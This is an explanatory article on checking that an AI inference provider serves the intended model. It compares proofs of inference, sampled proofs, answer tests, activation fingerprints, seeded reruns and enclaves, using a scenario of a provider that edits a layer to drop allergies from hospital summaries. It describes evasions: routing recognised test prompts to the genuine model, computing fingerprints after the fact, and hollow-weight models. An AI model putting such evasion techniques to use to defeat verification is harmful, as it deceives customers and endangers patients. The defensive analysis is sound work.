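*BitFlipScope* (2025) describes an older method that checks only the most sensitive weights. The method uses a secret key to compute a short code from those weights, then repeatedly recalculates the code and compares it with a stored copy. A mismatch shows that something has changed but not where, so BitFlipScope adds a way to trace the damage to a particular block of the model.

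### Proving the whole calculation

A cryptographic proof of inference lets the hospital check that a particular model produced a particular answer, without trusting the provider or its hardware. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system for open models that works roughly like this:

1. The model's publisher releases a commitment, a hash that fixes every weight. Anyone with the weights can recalculate it.
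2. The hospital sends a letter and a random number, which determines any random choices the model makes. The provider returns a summary.
3. The provider runs the letter and summary through the model together, records the intermediate numbers and commits to that record as well.
4. A hash of the commitments supplies random challenges, so the provider can't tailor its record to them. For each matrix multiplication, the provider shows that a random combination of the results matches the inputs and weights, much as in Freivalds' check. For functions such as exponentials, it shows that every pair of input and output appears in a fixed table.
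5. The hospital checks the provider's responses against the commitments.

Each attempt to prove a wrong answer has about a 1 in 2¹⁰³ chance of success. The proof also exposes hidden instructions, because the hospital checks the full sequence of tokens that went into the model.

A zero-knowledge proof does the same without revealing anything else, such as the weights. The largest language model proved this way is Llama 4 Maverick, with about 400 billion weights. Anthropic and its collaborators proved it with FlashProve, which they released in November 2026. The table compares the figures in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) with Solberg's for a smaller model.

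| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
| GPU | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| Tokens in the request | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Proving time per token | 9 ms | 23 ms |
| Time to check on a CPU | 17 to 21 s | 19 s |
| Size of the proof | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

FlashProve is faster partly because Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 17 billion weights for each token. Each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the model. This doesn't matter if the weights are already public.

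Proofs have become much faster. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model, or about 51 seconds per token. Some older estimates of proving time were also too high. Solberg lists 803 seconds as the time zkLLM, a system from 2024, needs to prove 2,048 tokens together, or about 0.4 seconds per token. *DiFR* (2025) repeats a calculation that multiplies the 803 seconds by the number of tokens, which gives 18 days for 2,000 tokens.

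### What a proof costs the provider

Help Net Security puts FlashProve's overhead at about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, and 94 times at the heaviest load. Solberg reports a factor of 50 for the 4,096-token request, or about 90 when compared with faster serving software.

As with enclaves, these factors depend on the baseline. Solberg's request was nearly all prompt, with only 16 generated tokens, and a GPU processes prompt tokens much faster than it generates new ones. Generating one token for a single user took 37 milliseconds, and proving it took 23. With 32 users at once, the GPU generated a token every 2.3 milliseconds, so proving a token took about ten times as long as generating it. A busy service would therefore need many more GPUs, while a hospital summarising one letter at a time might only have to wait somewhat longer.

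The provider also has to serve a different version of the model. Rounding in floating-point arithmetic can vary between runs, so both systems use whole numbers instead. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B gave the highest probability to the same next token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions. On two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions scored at most 1.6 percentage points lower on MMLU.

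A provider that serves the ordinary model can't simply add proofs later. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that Anthropic's researchers examined 192 replies from ordinary inference, and none matched the whole-number model's top-ranked token at every position. FlashProve has a looser setting that accepts such differences, but it does not show how the provider generated the text.

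Customers need to get the commitment from someone other than the provider, or the provider could commit to the altered model and produce valid proofs for its answers. Secret weights also allow an attack called Hollow-LLM, cited in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), in which a provider fills a nominally large model with zeros or other trivial weights that require little computation. The hospital avoids both problems by using an open model and calculating the commitment itself.

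### Proving a random sample

A provider can save time by proving only a few randomly chosen parts of the calculation. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the provider splits Llama-2-70B into 163 pieces, commits to the data passing between them, and then proves five pieces, two fixed and three random. For a context of at most eight tokens, committing and proving took 1,259 seconds on CPUs, and checking took 46 seconds.

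If the provider cheated in only one of the other pieces, the three random picks would include that piece about 2% of the time. The provider could falsify about 37 answers before the hospital had a 50% chance of catching it.

Song's system also proves samples, but it lets the provider keep its ordinary software and arithmetic. Each sampled piece only has to be correct within a tolerance for rounding. On Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, one proof took 450 seconds to produce on a GPU and 11 seconds to check on a CPU. The error rate was at most about one in a million, but only for large-scale cheating. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation for every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 in the version with the lowest error rate. Song chose the default to catch providers that swap or compress the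 whole model, and explicitly leaves small changes to the output out of scope.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that checks even less of the calculation. On Llama-2-7B, the provider committed to its work in 5.8 milliseconds and the customer checked a proof in 12.4 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for the same model. But each proof covers only the neurons on one path through the network, so it is much weaker evidence than a zkLLM proof.

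### Testing the answers

Proofs and most other checks require the provider's cooperation. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) identifies only one check that a customer can run alone, model equality testing. The customer sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then uses a statistical test to decide whether the two sets of answers come from the same distribution. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. Song cites a later study in which the test failed when the provider used another model for 20% or less of the requests.

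*One Token Is Enough* (2026) warns that a provider may also recognise well-known test prompts and send them to the genuine model. Its own test identifies models from their one-token answers to simple prompts, using at most a few hundred tokens. Customers can make a test harder to recognise by using new prompts that resemble their normal requests.

### Repeating the calculation elsewhere

Someone with a trusted copy of the model can run it on the provider's text and compare the details of the two runs. This is faster than generating the answer again, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

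*TOPLOC*, from 2025, compares activations, the numbers passed between a model's layers. The provider sends a fingerprint of them that takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the activations themselves with Llama 3.1 8B. The checker allows for small differences between types of GPU. In tests, it detected every change to the model, prompt or number format and raised no false alarms.

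However, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a provider could generate any text, then run the genuine model over it and send the resulting fingerprints. These would match because they show how the genuine model processes the text, regardless of what produced it.

*DiFR* closes this gap, without adding work for the provider, by also checking how the model chose each token. The provider and checker agree on a seed for the random number generator, so the checker can work out which token the genuine model would have picked at each position. Rounding differences occasionally change the choice, but altering the model changes it more often. When *DiFR* compared output from a model compressed to 4 bits with output from the original, 300 tokens were enough to rank the compressed model's output as more suspicious over 99.9% of the time.

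Compressing a model's weights to 4 bits each changes nearly all of them, so a small edit may be much harder to detect. Making the arithmetic exactly repeatable would help, because any difference would then be evidence of tampering. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) cites GPU software from Thinking Machines Lab that makes the arithmetic repeatable, and the serving program SGLang has adopted this software.

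If the customer has no trusted machine, other parties can check the model. In *VeriLLM* (2025), members of a network recompute parts of one another's work and test for signs of compression. Verde, another such system, needs only one honest participant, but Song reports that its repeatable arithmetic slows 32-bit inference on a GPU by 58% to 98%.

### The provider with the edited layer

The table shows how each method applies to the provider that edited one layer so that the model leaves out allergies, assuming that the hospital has the correct hash or commitment.

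| Method | Prevents the edit? | Detects it? | Relies on a chip maker's key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed weights, checked by the provider | No | No | No |
| Bit-flip detector, run by the provider | No | No | No |
| Proof of the whole calculation | No | Yes, in every altered summary | No |
| Proof of a random sample | No | Sometimes | No |
| Statistical test of answers | No | Unlikely | No |
| Activation fingerprints | No | No, if the provider makes them afterwards | No |
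| Rerun with a shared seed | No | Probably, if the hospital reruns an altered summary | No |
| Enclave, attacked with software only | Yes, unless it has a flaw | Not needed | Yes |
| Enclave, with the server open | No | No | Yes |

The signature check and the bit-flip detector fail because the provider runs them. The provider can skip the signature check, or use an unaltered copy of the model to answer the detector's fixed test.

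With a full proof, the provider can still edit the model, but it can't produce a valid proof for a summary that the intended model would not have written. It can refuse to supply a proof, in which case the hospital should discard the summary. For the other 99 summaries in a hundred, the provider could run the intended model and produce a valid proof, which does no harm because the hospital receives what the intended model would have written.

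A statistical test will probably miss the edit because it affects only 1% of summaries. Regenerating an affected summary with the intended model and the same seed should work better, since the intended model would probably have mentioned the allergy where the edited one omitted it.

Of the methods in the table, only the enclave can prevent the edit, and it can't do so if the provider opens the server. It is also the only one that can hide the hospital's letters from the provider, which otherwise needs to read a letter to summarise it.

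### Combining an enclave with other checks

Signatures and enclaves complement each other. A signature shows which weights the publisher intended, which an enclave alone can't do, but the provider could skip checking it. If the measured program inside the enclave does the check, the provider can't remove it without changing the measurement.

Running a bit-flip detector inside a confidential virtual machine would also help, because the provider could no longer fake the result using software outside the machine. The detector could catch lasting changes in GPU memory, which has no authentication tags. A provider that can alter the server's own memory might still change the weights between tests. Neither combination stops a provider with a forged attestation.

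To protect against forgery, the hospital could rerun a random sample of summaries on a machine it trusts. It should choose the sample after it receives the summaries, so the provider can't treat those letters differently. The machine would need little capacity, because it would process only a few letters and could read each finished summary in one pass. This check covers forged attestations, altered memory and a compromised GPU, because it tests the summary instead of the evidence about the server.

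Catching a provider that alters few answers would take time. Suppose the hospital reruns 5% of its summaries, and a rerun always exposes an altered one. Out of 1,000 summaries, about ten would be missing an allergy, and the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To be 95% sure of catching the provider, the hospital would have to receive 59 altered summaries. Spot checks may deter a provider that wants to keep its customers, but they don't protect the patients whose summaries went unchecked.

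A full proof for every summary would protect those patients too. The provider needs the letter to produce the proof, so the proving software would also have to run inside the TEE to keep the letter private. Someone who broke the TEE could then read the letters but could not pass off an altered summary as genuine.

The provider could reduce the computing work by proving only a random sample of answers, as long as it commits to every answer before learning which ones it must prove. Song found that proving took about 103 times as long in total as ordinary inference for a single user, so proving 1% of the answers would roughly double the computing work. Each altered summary would then have a 1% chance of being exposed, compared with 5% if the hospital reran one summary in twenty itself.
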